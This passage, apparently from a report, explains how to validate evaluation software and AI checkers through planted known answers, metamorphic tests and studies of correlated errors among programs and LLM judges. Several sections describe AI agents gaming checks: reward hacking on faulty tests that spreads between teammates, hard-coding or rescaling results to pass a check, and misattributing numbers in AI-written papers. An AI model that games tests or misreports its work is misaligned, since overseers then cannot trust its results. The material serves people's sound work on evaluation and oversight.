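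With four positions, the average cancels the shape of an oval ball, because each quarter turn puts a hollow where there was a bulge. But a ball with four equal bulges looks the same after every quarter turn, so the average keeps the whole pattern and the operator will attribute it to the spindle. Five positions would remove this pattern but keep one with five bulges. Comparing the results from four and five positions would reveal either pattern, and the simplest pattern to survive both tests has twenty bulges. Evans and Kestner (1996), in *Test Optics Error Removal*, proved the same limit for tests of optical surfaces.

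### Building test data from a chosen answer

To test a program that analyses measurements, a tester can choose an answer, construct data that must lead to it and check whether the program finds it. *A Methodology for Testing Spreadsheets and Other Packages Used in Metrology* (Cook, Cox and colleagues, 1999) recommends this over running a more trustworthy program on the same data. Britain's National Physical Laboratory found such reference software very demanding to write, and working from a chosen answer could take a small fraction of the effort.

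Their simplest example is the standard deviation, for which textbooks give two formulas:

s = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)]

s = √[(Σxᵢ² − n x̄²) / (n − 1)]

Here x̄ is the mean of the n readings. The formulas are mathematically equivalent, but the second subtracts two large and nearly equal numbers. For example, three weighings of a 10-kilogram weight at 10,000.01, 10,000.02 and 10,000.03 grams have a standard deviation of 0.01 grams. For these readings, the second formula subtracts 300,001,200.0012 from 300,001,200.0014. A calculator that keeps ten digits rounds both to 300,001,200.0 and gives a standard deviation of zero.

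This fault was common. Cook and colleagues cite a comparison of eight software packages and calculators on weighing data. None got the standard deviation right to two figures. The problem is worst for the most precise measurements, because their scatter is smallest compared with their mean.

Software that calculates a standard deviation is easy to test, because adding the same number to every reading must leave the result unchanged. Cook and colleagues shifted an easy set of readings progressively further from zero, which gave them 50 sets of increasing difficulty with the same known answer. The good formula handled them all, while the bad one lost more and more digits. In almost 15% of the sets, though, the bad formula happened to be as accurate as the good one, so someone who tried only one set could easily have missed the problem.

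The method also works for fitting a line to data. Suppose we choose the line y = 1 + 2x, which gives 1, 3, 5 and 7 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and add the deviations +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 to get the data 1.1, 2.9, 4.9 and 7.1. The deviations add up to zero, and so do their products with x (0 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.3), so they do not change the best-fitting line. A correct program must therefore return an intercept of 1 and a slope of 2. Any multiple of the same deviations gives another test with the same answer.

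Forbes, Smith and Kok (2015), in *Generation of Reference Data for Software Validation*, applied this to curve fitting in ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits. For a straight line, the program did almost as well as possible. For a more complicated curve with six coefficients, the residuals (the gaps between the data and the curve) lost up to 4.2 more digits than they would have with ideal software. The coefficients lost only 0.4, so a tester who looked only at them would have missed the problem.

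Forbes and colleagues worked on a European project that turned such data sets into an online service. EURAMET's *Trusting complex software* describes the use of this service for coordinate measuring machines, which check the dimensions of manufactured parts. The software for these machines is so complex that checking every line of code is extremely difficult.

Cook and colleagues also discuss checks that need no known answer, such as taking the sine of a number and then the inverse sine, which should return the original number. They warn that passing such a check is not enough, because two functions can undo each other and both be wrong. For example, sine and inverse sine functions that work in degrees will pass even if the user needs radians. An evaluation script could have a similar fault if one part stores "honest" as 1 and another part reads 1 back as "honest", but both use the wrong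 definition of honest.

### Planting a law of nature in simulated data

Particle physicists test a much larger calculation in the same way. Parton distribution functions describe how a proton's momentum is distributed among the quarks and gluons that make it up. Nobody can measure these functions directly, so the NNPDF collaboration infers them by fitting neural networks to thousands of results from particle colliders and other experiments. No more accurate method exists to check the outcome.

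Deans (2014) explains the procedure in *Closure testing the NNPDF3.0 methodology*. The physicists pick an existing set of distributions and pretend it is the truth. They calculate what every experiment would have measured if it were, and add random noise that matches the experiments' stated uncertainties. They then run their usual fit, which does not use the planted distributions, and compare its output with them. They can also leave out the noise to see whether the fit works under ideal conditions.

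The fit also has to get its uncertainties right. *SIMUnet* (2024) gives the usual criterion that, across many fits, the 68% confidence bands should cover the planted law 68% of the time. Deans reports that the method met this standard. It also recovered two planted sets, one in which strange quarks and their antiparticles have identical distributions and one in which they do not.

Barontini, Costantini and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *Evaluating the faithfulness of PDF uncertainties in the presence of inconsistent data*. They generated data with the correct systematic errors but gave the fitting program values that were too small for some of them, as if an experiment had overlooked part of its uncertainty. The table shows how often the truth lay within one standard uncertainty of the fitted value, by the fit's own estimate of that uncertainty, which should be 68% of the time.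 "Understated" means that the program assumed these errors were 40% of their true size in the first two rows and 33% in the last.

| Data with understated errors | Errors stated correctly | Errors understated | Errors left out entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 of 2,576 points | 72% | 64% | 52% |
| 48 of 3,772 points | 74% | 69% | 63% |
| 171 of 3,793 points | 75% | 70% | 45% |

The fit tolerated large mistakes in the stated uncertainties, partly because it slightly overstates its own uncertainty when the data are sound. It failed when systematic errors were left out completely. The damage depended less on how many points were faulty than on whether other data could correct them. The 171 points in the last row concern jets (sprays of particles) and largely determine the distribution of gluons in one range of momentum. Leaving out their systematic errors did more harm than doing the same to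 860 points in the first row. Some of these errors are common to several experiments, so the change affected 607 points to some degree. For a few quantities that depend heavily on gluons, the fit's actual error was more than five times as large as it should have been.

With real data nobody knows the truth, so physicists cannot calculate these percentages. Barontini and colleagues used their simulations to develop a test for faulty data. They repeat the fit with a suspect data set given as much weight as all the others together. If the fit still matches the suspect data poorly, or now matches other data much worse, the suspect set conflicts with the rest. Because they had planted the faults themselves, they could measure how often the test flagged a faulty set and how often it wrongly flagged a sound one.

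These tests have a serious limitation, which is that they cannot detect an error shared by the simulation and the analysis. Deans notes that the details of the physical theory do not matter as long as the same theory generates the data and fits them. Suppose someone simulates Millikan's oil drops with a planted electron charge of 1.602 and Millikan's incorrect viscosity. Analysing the simulated drops with the same viscosity would return exactly 1.602. The analysis would pass the closure test and still give too low a charge for real drops.

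The same applies to the deception example. Suppose the training method cuts deception by 6 points on average, from 20% to 14%, and the retrained model's rate varies by 3 points (one standard deviation) from one training run to the next. An agent that calculates its error bar only from the choice of 500 prompts will produce 95% intervals that extend about 4.6 points on each side of the estimate. In simulations that include the variation between runs, these intervals contain the planted 6 points only about 78% of the time, so the closure test reveals the mistake. If the agent also leaves this variation out of the simulation, the intervals will contain the planted value 95% of the time, and the test will miss the mistake.

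### Changing the input in a known way

A tester who does not know the right output may still know how it should change when the input changes. For example, adding a constant to every reading must leave the standard deviation unchanged, and doubling every reading must double it. Computer scientists call checking code against such relations metamorphic testing.

Researchers have used it on language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a review of 1,024 papers that produced 191 rules for 24 language tasks. One rule is that a paraphrase of the input should produce the same output. Another is that swapping two names in a one-way relationship, such as employer and employee, should reverse the relationship the model reports. The researchers built 36 rules into a testing program.

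*LLMORPH* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and two other older models broke the rules 18% of the time on average in 561,267 tests. The method also found faults that conventional tests with labelled answers had missed. Some violations are not faults, because a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, so a different answer may be correct. The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task, so the 18% is not an error rate.

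*From Untestable to Testable* also points out that when ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty line, whereas the cause of a language model's failure may lie anywhere in billions of parameters.

Both problems are smaller for evaluation code. A script that counts deceptive replies is ordinary software, and many of the rules it must satisfy are exact. Shuffling the prompts or entering every reply twice must not change the deception rate. Changing one honest reply among 500 into a deceptive one must raise the rate by exactly 0.2 percentage points. If the script uses a language model to label the replies, that step is ambiguous again, but the rest of the script can still be tested exactly.

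### Checking the script that scored deception

The truncation bug from the deception example cuts off 30% of the retrained model's longer replies and counts them as honest. Suppose someone unaware of the bug runs a series of checks on stored replies, so that the models cannot vary between checks.

The simplest check compares a model with itself. It uses the same stored replies from the original model as both "before" and "after", so the change must be exactly zero. A nonzero change would expose a script that treats the two sides differently, for example by allowing 400 words on one side and 200 on the other. The replies must be stored ones because, if the model wrote 500 new replies for the second side, chance would give the difference a standard uncertainty of about 2.5 points.

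Swapping the two models' replies is a form of reversal. The reported change must keep its size and switch its sign, and any part that keeps its sign comes from the evaluation script.

To plant a known answer, the tester assembles 500 replies, 300 honest and 200 deceptive. The script must report that 60% are honest. The tester can do this with short replies or with replies as long as the retrained model's. The tester can also add a long, harmless ending to each of the original model's replies, and the script must still report a deception rate of 20% for that model.

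| Check | Correct result | Result with the truncation bug | Does it find the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the original model with itself | No change | No change | No |
| Exchange "before" and "after" | Same size, opposite sign | A 6-point cut becomes a 6-point rise | No |
| 500 short planted replies, 60% honest | 60% honest | 60% honest | No |
| 500 planted replies as long as the retrained model's, 60% honest | 60% honest | 72% honest | Yes |
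| Add a long, harmless ending to the original model's replies | 20% deceptive | 0% deceptive | Yes |

In the fourth check, the script cuts off 60 of the 200 deceptive replies (30%) and counts them as honest, so it reports 360 honest replies out of 500 instead of 300. Both successful checks vary the length of the replies, which triggers the bug. Comparing the original model with itself doesn't reveal the bug because neither side has long replies. The exchange doesn't reveal it either, because the error moves with the long replies when they are swapped.

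The tester can choose better checks by looking at how the two models' replies differ. Besides being longer, the retrained model's replies might contain more lists, refusals or hedging. For each difference, the tester can plant replies with that feature and see whether the score stays correct. The tester does not need to know in advance which bug the script contains.

### When an AI judge compares two models

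Many evaluations do not count replies but have a language model judge which of two is better. Such a judge may favour whichever reply it sees first. Suppose a judge scores how much more honest the first reply is than the second. Averaged over all prompts, the score is +7 when the retrained model's reply comes first and −3 when the original model's does. Let D be the real difference between the models and b the bonus for coming first:

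D + b = 7
−D + b = −3

Half the difference between the two scores gives D = 5, and half their sum gives b = 2. The method is the same as for the spirit level, except that here the quantity of interest changes sign instead of the error.

The calculation assumes that the bonus is the same in both orders. If the judge gave the retrained model's replies a bonus of 4 for coming first but gave the original model's replies none, a real difference of 3 would produce the same scores of +7 and −3. Swapping the order also doesn't remove a preference for long replies, because a reply is the same length in either position. If the judge adds 2 points for the retrained model's longer replies, those 2 points are part of the apparent difference of 5.

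Adding a third model closes a loop, as with angles around a point. The judge compares the retrained model with the original, the original with the third model, and the third model with the retrained one, always seeing the first-named model first. The real differences might be 5, 4 and −9, which add up to zero. With a bonus of 2 for coming first, the scores are 7, 6 and −7. These add up to 6, so the bonus is 6/3 = 2, the same value that swapping gave.

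The closure test only works if the judge compares each pair of models separately. If the script gives each model a single score and subtracts, the three differences always add up to zero. For example, deception rates of 20%, 14% and 17% give differences of 6, −3 and −3 percentage points, and random scores would also give a sum of zero. An agent could present this zero as a successful check although it contains no information.

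Even with separate comparisons, a nonzero total does not prove that the judge favours the first reply. The judge may look mainly at accuracy in one pair and at tone in another, so that its preferences run in a circle. Swapping the order within each pair can distinguish the two explanations. If the bonus for coming first is the only problem, the corrected differences will add up to zero, apart from random error.

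### Wrong results that pass every check

A bug-free script can still produce a misleading result. If test prompts leaked into the training data, the script will score both the model's replies and planted replies correctly, because the fault is in the model's training. Rewording the prompts can help reveal the leak, since a model that has memorized the exact wording may do worse on a paraphrase. But a model that has learned the content of the answers may do equally well on both.

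The benchmark may also measure the wrong quantity. The agent's script, for example, counts false statements, so a model that misleads people with true but selective statements will get a good score, and none of the checks on the script will detect the problem.

Planted replies could reveal this if some of them were misleading without containing a false statement. But if the agent wrote the planted replies itself, it probably used the same definition as in the script. It would plant 200 false statements, the script would find all 200, and the score would be a perfect 60%. This error has the same symmetry as the test, so the test can't reveal it, just as quarter turns of a ball can't reveal its four bulges. Closure tests in physics fail in the same way when physicists use the same faulty theory to generate and fit the data. Someone other than the agent should therefore write the planted replies,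 preferably without having seen the script. A second, independently written script may also help, but only if its author makes different mistakes.

Finally, a test that uses planted replies is only as reliable as their labels. Labels are harder to establish for deception than for arithmetic, where a tester can make a problem as hard as necessary and still know the answer. People agree that an obvious lie is deceptive but may disagree about a carefully worded evasion. A script can therefore score perfectly on a test with only clear cases and still fail on subtle ones. A tester can partly address this by telling a model a fact and instructing it to conceal that fact from the user, which settles the intention in advance. However, a model that deceives on instruction may not write the same kind of reply as one that deceives without being told to.

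### When the agent can see the checks

A closure test is less reliable once the agent knows what it contains. In the crudest case, the agent writes code that recognizes the planted file and prints 60%. The agent can also defeat the test without intending to cheat. Suppose the only check uses the long planted replies, and the agent learns that its script found 140 deceptive replies instead of 200. It does not find the truncation bug, but it notices that multiplying every count by 200/140 makes the check pass. The original model's replies were never cut off, so this raises its reported deception rate from 20% to about 29%, while the retrained model's rate rises from 14% to 20%. The false improvement grows from 6 points to almost 9.

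The short planted replies would expose this correction, because the script would now count only 43% of them as honest instead of 60%. Adding different checks makes such accidental fits less likely. It also helps to tell the agent only that a check failed, not by how much or in which direction, as under the CIPM rules for outliers.

Keeping the checks secret is even safer, which is why automated alignment studies use hidden test sets. Testers choose the answer first and then build data to match it, so they can easily make new sets. If they draw the honest share at random from the whole percentages from 10% to 90%, a script that always prints 60% has a 1 in 81 chance of passing. With three sets, its chance of passing all three is about 1 in 530,000.

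A script could still label replies correctly only when the data look like a test. To prevent this, the tester can mix planted replies with the real ones and later check how the script labelled them. If ten of the planted replies are deceptive and match the retrained model's replies in length, the truncation bug will cause the script to mislabel at least one of the ten in about 97% of cases. The planted replies must also resemble the real ones in style and format, and the agent must not be able to change the script after seeing the file.

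## Experiments on whether separate checkers make separate mistakes

A majority vote among separately written evaluation scripts corrects a mistake only if most of the scripts avoid it. Long before AI could write code, software engineers began to study how often separate authors make the same mistakes. They were interested in N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output counts as correct. Airbus used two versions on the A310, and a lasting disagreement between them disconnected the system that moved the wing flaps.

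### Twenty-seven programs for one task

If two programs each fail once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case once in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence system from the same specification. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor and produced 241 yes-or-no results along the way.

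The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases, and the excess is about 100 standard deviations. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Two independent programs with those failure rates would probably never have failed on the same case.

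Students 3,000 miles apart made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot one of the possible orders. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood some geometry and numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

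Even programs written independently and without a shared fault can fail together more often than their overall failure rates suggest, because some cases are harder than others. If 1% of cases are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of these and on no others, each program fails in 0.1% of all cases. Two programs then fail together in 1% × 10% × 10%, or 0.01%, of all cases. This is 100 times the 0.0001% found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

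Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed about 700 times per million cases on average, and a majority of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, a majority would have failed about once per million cases.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected to the study. They attributed the result to casual programming by students, too little testing and a specification only six pages long. They also cited a six-program UCLA experiment that had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The six-program experiment had counted identical faults in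 the code instead of coincident failures, so it had not tested independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

The critics may have been right that a stricter process would have removed some of the common faults, but they had no controlled experiment to show it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a larger study, led by NASA, that used 20 programs from four universities. The study supported Knight and Leveson's finding that failures were not independent. The paper's co-authors included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics.

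### The same task for AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million test cases.

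Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. This excess is smaller than in 1986, mainly because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, which raised the expected number. The Pascal programs alone had 419 coincident failures, compared with 2.7 expected.

The most common fault was in how programs tested whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, as the specification requires. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

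Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. They consider this strong evidence that the method is useful, but most of the gain came from outvoting the one very poor program, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. The worst groups failed on 419 cases, apparently because at least two of their three programs had the same fault.

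The students' programs were individually less reliable than the agents', but majority votes among three student programs failed less often, about 40 times per million compared with 131 for the agents'. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test cases and reference programs, but it suggests that the students' mistakes were more varied.

### When two models are both wrong

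Multiple-choice tests let researchers compare hundreds of models and see whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

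Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. On HuggingFace, sharing an architecture added another 8 points. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often, by about 14 points on Helm and 5 on HuggingFace.

Overall agreement is harder to interpret, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of the questions even if they are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

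κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed rate of agreement and c_exp is the rate for unrelated models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. By chance, both are right 64% of the time and both choose the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, of the time, so c_exp is 65.3%. If they agree on 75% of the questions, κ is 9.7/34.7, or 0.28. Unrelated models would score 0. (The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, instead of only its final answer.)

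Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy, so a judge is likely to overlook a mistake it would have made itself. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

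More recent models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies was better and compared their choices with reference labels. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. This means that when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. By the formula for the effective number of checkers, the three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

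Faulty labels could account for part of this correlation, because good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong, and that three judges make independent errors and are each truly 95% accurate. Scored against those labels, the judges would appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among weaker judges. This result is less reassuring for judges that are rarely wrong, because faulty labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

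The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a group is wrong on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all fifteen models in one group were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, about 3%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted far fewer.

### Human analysts with the same data

Errors are correlated among people too, though perhaps less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human figures come from earlier research, so the gap may partly reflect different questions. Some sets of questions produce more correlated errors than others, for example because an event that nobody expected pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

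People can analyse the same data in very different ways. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same records of football matches and asked them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates of a dark-skinned player's odds of getting a red card ranged from 11% lower than a light-skinned player's to almost three times as high, with a median of 31% higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

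One team's error bar would not have included most of this variation, which came from reasonable differences in method, such as which other player characteristics to account for. But all 29 teams used the same ratings of players' skin tone, so a bias in those ratings would have affected every result.

If every team had used the same AI agent, their estimates might have been closer together but no more accurate. In Anthropic's trial, most of the professional analysts chose the option Claude Code favoured. An agent that favours the same option for everyone would remove some of the disagreement that reveals doubtful choices.

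### Agents that can see one another's work

Agents can also influence one another directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and doing so counted as cheating. In many experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' programs, in which each program was usually marked "accepted" or "rejected".

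When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In a vote among three agents who decide separately and each have a 7% chance of cheating, a majority will cheat about 1.4% of the time. That rises to 99% if all three have seen the same accepted cheat and each therefore has a 94% chance of cheating.

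Comparing the agents' code might not reveal the influence. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so the programs could have looked independent.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and the agents had had no contact, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Their instructions included a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and Vaid traced the cheating to that sentence. Of 68 agents working alone with the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not have the sentence. Like Millikan's value for the viscosity of air, the sentence was a shared input that could mislead everyone who received it.

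Catching cheating programs only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating programs, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, with one agent in each network set to cheat from the start. Each agent could see its six neighbours' programs but not whether they had been accepted. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

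It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with a deliberate fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They did not test whether an honest mistake, such as a poor definition of deception, would spread the same way. The kilogram comparisons avoid both kinds of influence by keeping results confidential until every laboratory has reported. A company that wants several agents to check a result could likewise keep their work separate until all have finished.

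### Which differences help, and what they cost

Someone who sets up several AI checkers can vary the model, the developer, the prompt or the programming language. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared several of these options in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages, with three kinds of prompt. Among programs that had passed a basic check, 88% were fully correct, and a majority vote of five raised this to 91%. If failures had been independent, voting would have raised it to about 95%, so it achieved 44% of the gain that independence would have given.

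Two other studies measured correlations between errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used questions asking for rough numerical estimates, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) used questions about images. In the table, a higher share of the possible gain or a lower correlation means that the mistakes are more independent.

| What varied | Measure | Same | Different | Source |
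|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Share of possible gain, vote of three | 41% | 44% | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Programming language | Share of possible gain, vote of three | 37% | 44% | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Model | Share of possible gain, vote of three | 27% | 44% | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Model | Correlation between errors | 0.91 | 0.59 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |
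| Model family | Correlation between errors | 0.67 | 0.53 | *Hidden Clones* |
| Company, leading models only | Correlation between errors | 0.40 | 0.42 | Hossain and colleagues |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference. Even so, with a correlation of 0.59, any number of checkers is equivalent to at most 1.7 independent ones. Choosing models from different companies did not reliably help, because in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company.

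Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models made less similar mistakes, whereas Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found the opposite. The twelve models Nogueira's team tested did not include the largest leading systems, and the weaker ones often made the same simple errors, which the stronger ones avoided. Mistakes might therefore become more varied as models improve and stop making simple errors, then more similar again among the best models, but no single experiment has covered the whole range of ability.

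Mixing strong and weak models produced the largest gain in independence. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of leading judges and small open models had a correlation of 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The correlation is low partly because the error rates differ. A judge that is wrong 11% of the time and one that is wrong 34% of the time cannot have a correlation above about 0.5, even if the weaker judge makes all the stronger judge's mistakes. When a leading judge was wrong, a small one was still wrong about 43% of the time, so its vote was only slightly better than a coin toss on the cases where correct votes were most needed.

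The extra independence also lowered accuracy. The mixed group's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Weak judges are more useful when the strong ones are not far ahead. On a second data set, about the safety of replies, the leading judges were much less accurate, and the mixed group was right more often than they were (71.3% against 68.0%).

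Using different models can reduce joint failures compared with using copies of one model, even when the different models are less accurate. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) describes a test based on the card game Hanabi, in which models had to work out what a teammate knew. Four different Claude models were less accurate than copies of Opus, the strongest of the four, but they were jointly wrong in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the copies.

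A vote can do worse than the best member of the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer often lost the vote.

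That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires an answer key. Without one, the alternative to voting is to use a typical model, which voting usually but not always beats. On the safety data, the three leading judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The researchers needed answer keys to calculate these percentages. For open-ended research, Hossain and colleagues advise first checking the judges on a small set of trusted examples, which shows how accurate they are and which mistakes they share.

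The AI models in these experiments also worked from the same questions, images or specifications, whereas the kilogram comparisons use Kibble balances and silicon spheres, which rely on different physical principles. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of changing the checker, but not how much more AI checkers would gain from using different data and methods.

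## What has been found when AI-generated research was checked

A paper written by an AI agent has no answer key like the one researchers used to count mistakes shared between models. Researchers can still check parts of the paper by tracing its numbers to the files the agent left behind, trying its method on tests the agent never saw, or asking a second judge to grade the same paper.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

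Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced the numbers in papers from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*. In this benchmark, nine AI agents each wrote a follow-up to each of fifteen recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and submitted their code, logs and result files with each paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the integrity of the 135 submissions and found that only 21 met every criterion.

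The judge's detailed verdicts do not fit the term "fabrication" well, though commentators tend to use it for such failures. Submissions failed the criteria on whether the paper matched the code 52% of the time, but failed those for outright misconduct, such as writing results directly into the code, about 1% of the time. One paper claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

To see where unsupported numbers came from, two of the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 matched the result the paper described, 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 appeared nowhere. The 47 misattributed numbers were most of the 53 unsupported ones, about 81% after correcting for how the researchers chose the sample. One paper reported that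 a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the 1.57 in the agent's files was a time in seconds. Other papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run as the average of several. The 6 missing numbers may also be real results that the agent never saved.

The obvious automatic check, searching the files for the number, is nearly useless against this kind of error. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label it in the files. If C is the set of words in the paper and E the set in the file, the score is

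s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where |C ∩ E| counts the words that occur in both sets and |C ∪ E| the words that occur in either. Suppose the paper supplies eight words and the file entry four. If three words match, there are nine different words in all, and the score is 3/(√9 × √8), or 0.35. If only one matches, the score is 1/(√11 × √8), or 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12.

The checker then repeats the calculation with ten false values close to the real one (for 0.4583, between 0.4573 and 0.4593). In a file full of similar results, a wrong value can easily appear next to the right words, so the checker certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than all ten false ones. An eleventh false value, left out of the calculation, served as a planted answer to test how often the checker could be fooled. The checker certified 1.3% of these planted numbers, compared with 18.9%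 when it relied on the words alone.

Of the 85 numbers it certified in the hand-labelled sample, 78 (92%) were correct, with a 95% interval from 84% to 97%. But it certifies only about a third of the numbers that have a proper source. In the part of the sample that the researchers kept for the final test, 19 of the 31 numbers it declined to certify were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right.

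Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognized nearly all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among 35 unsupported numbers that nobody had used to tune either method, the checker accepted 6 and the model 11. If their mistakes were independent, both would be expected to accept about two of the same numbers, and they shared one. Most pairs of language models make strongly correlated errors. The checker and the model appear not to, probably because the checker does not use a language model, though these counts are small.

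A certified number can still come from a bad experiment. If the agent in the deception example had reported its 14% correctly, the checker would have found 14% in the script's output and certified it, even though the truncation bug was still there.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 complete submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The judge gave one of those seven, Claude Opus 5.5, almost the same integrity score as Sol. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, so it may have checked headline figures that Opus reported correctly and missed the rest. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of Opus's numbers to test it.

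### The same papers with a second judge

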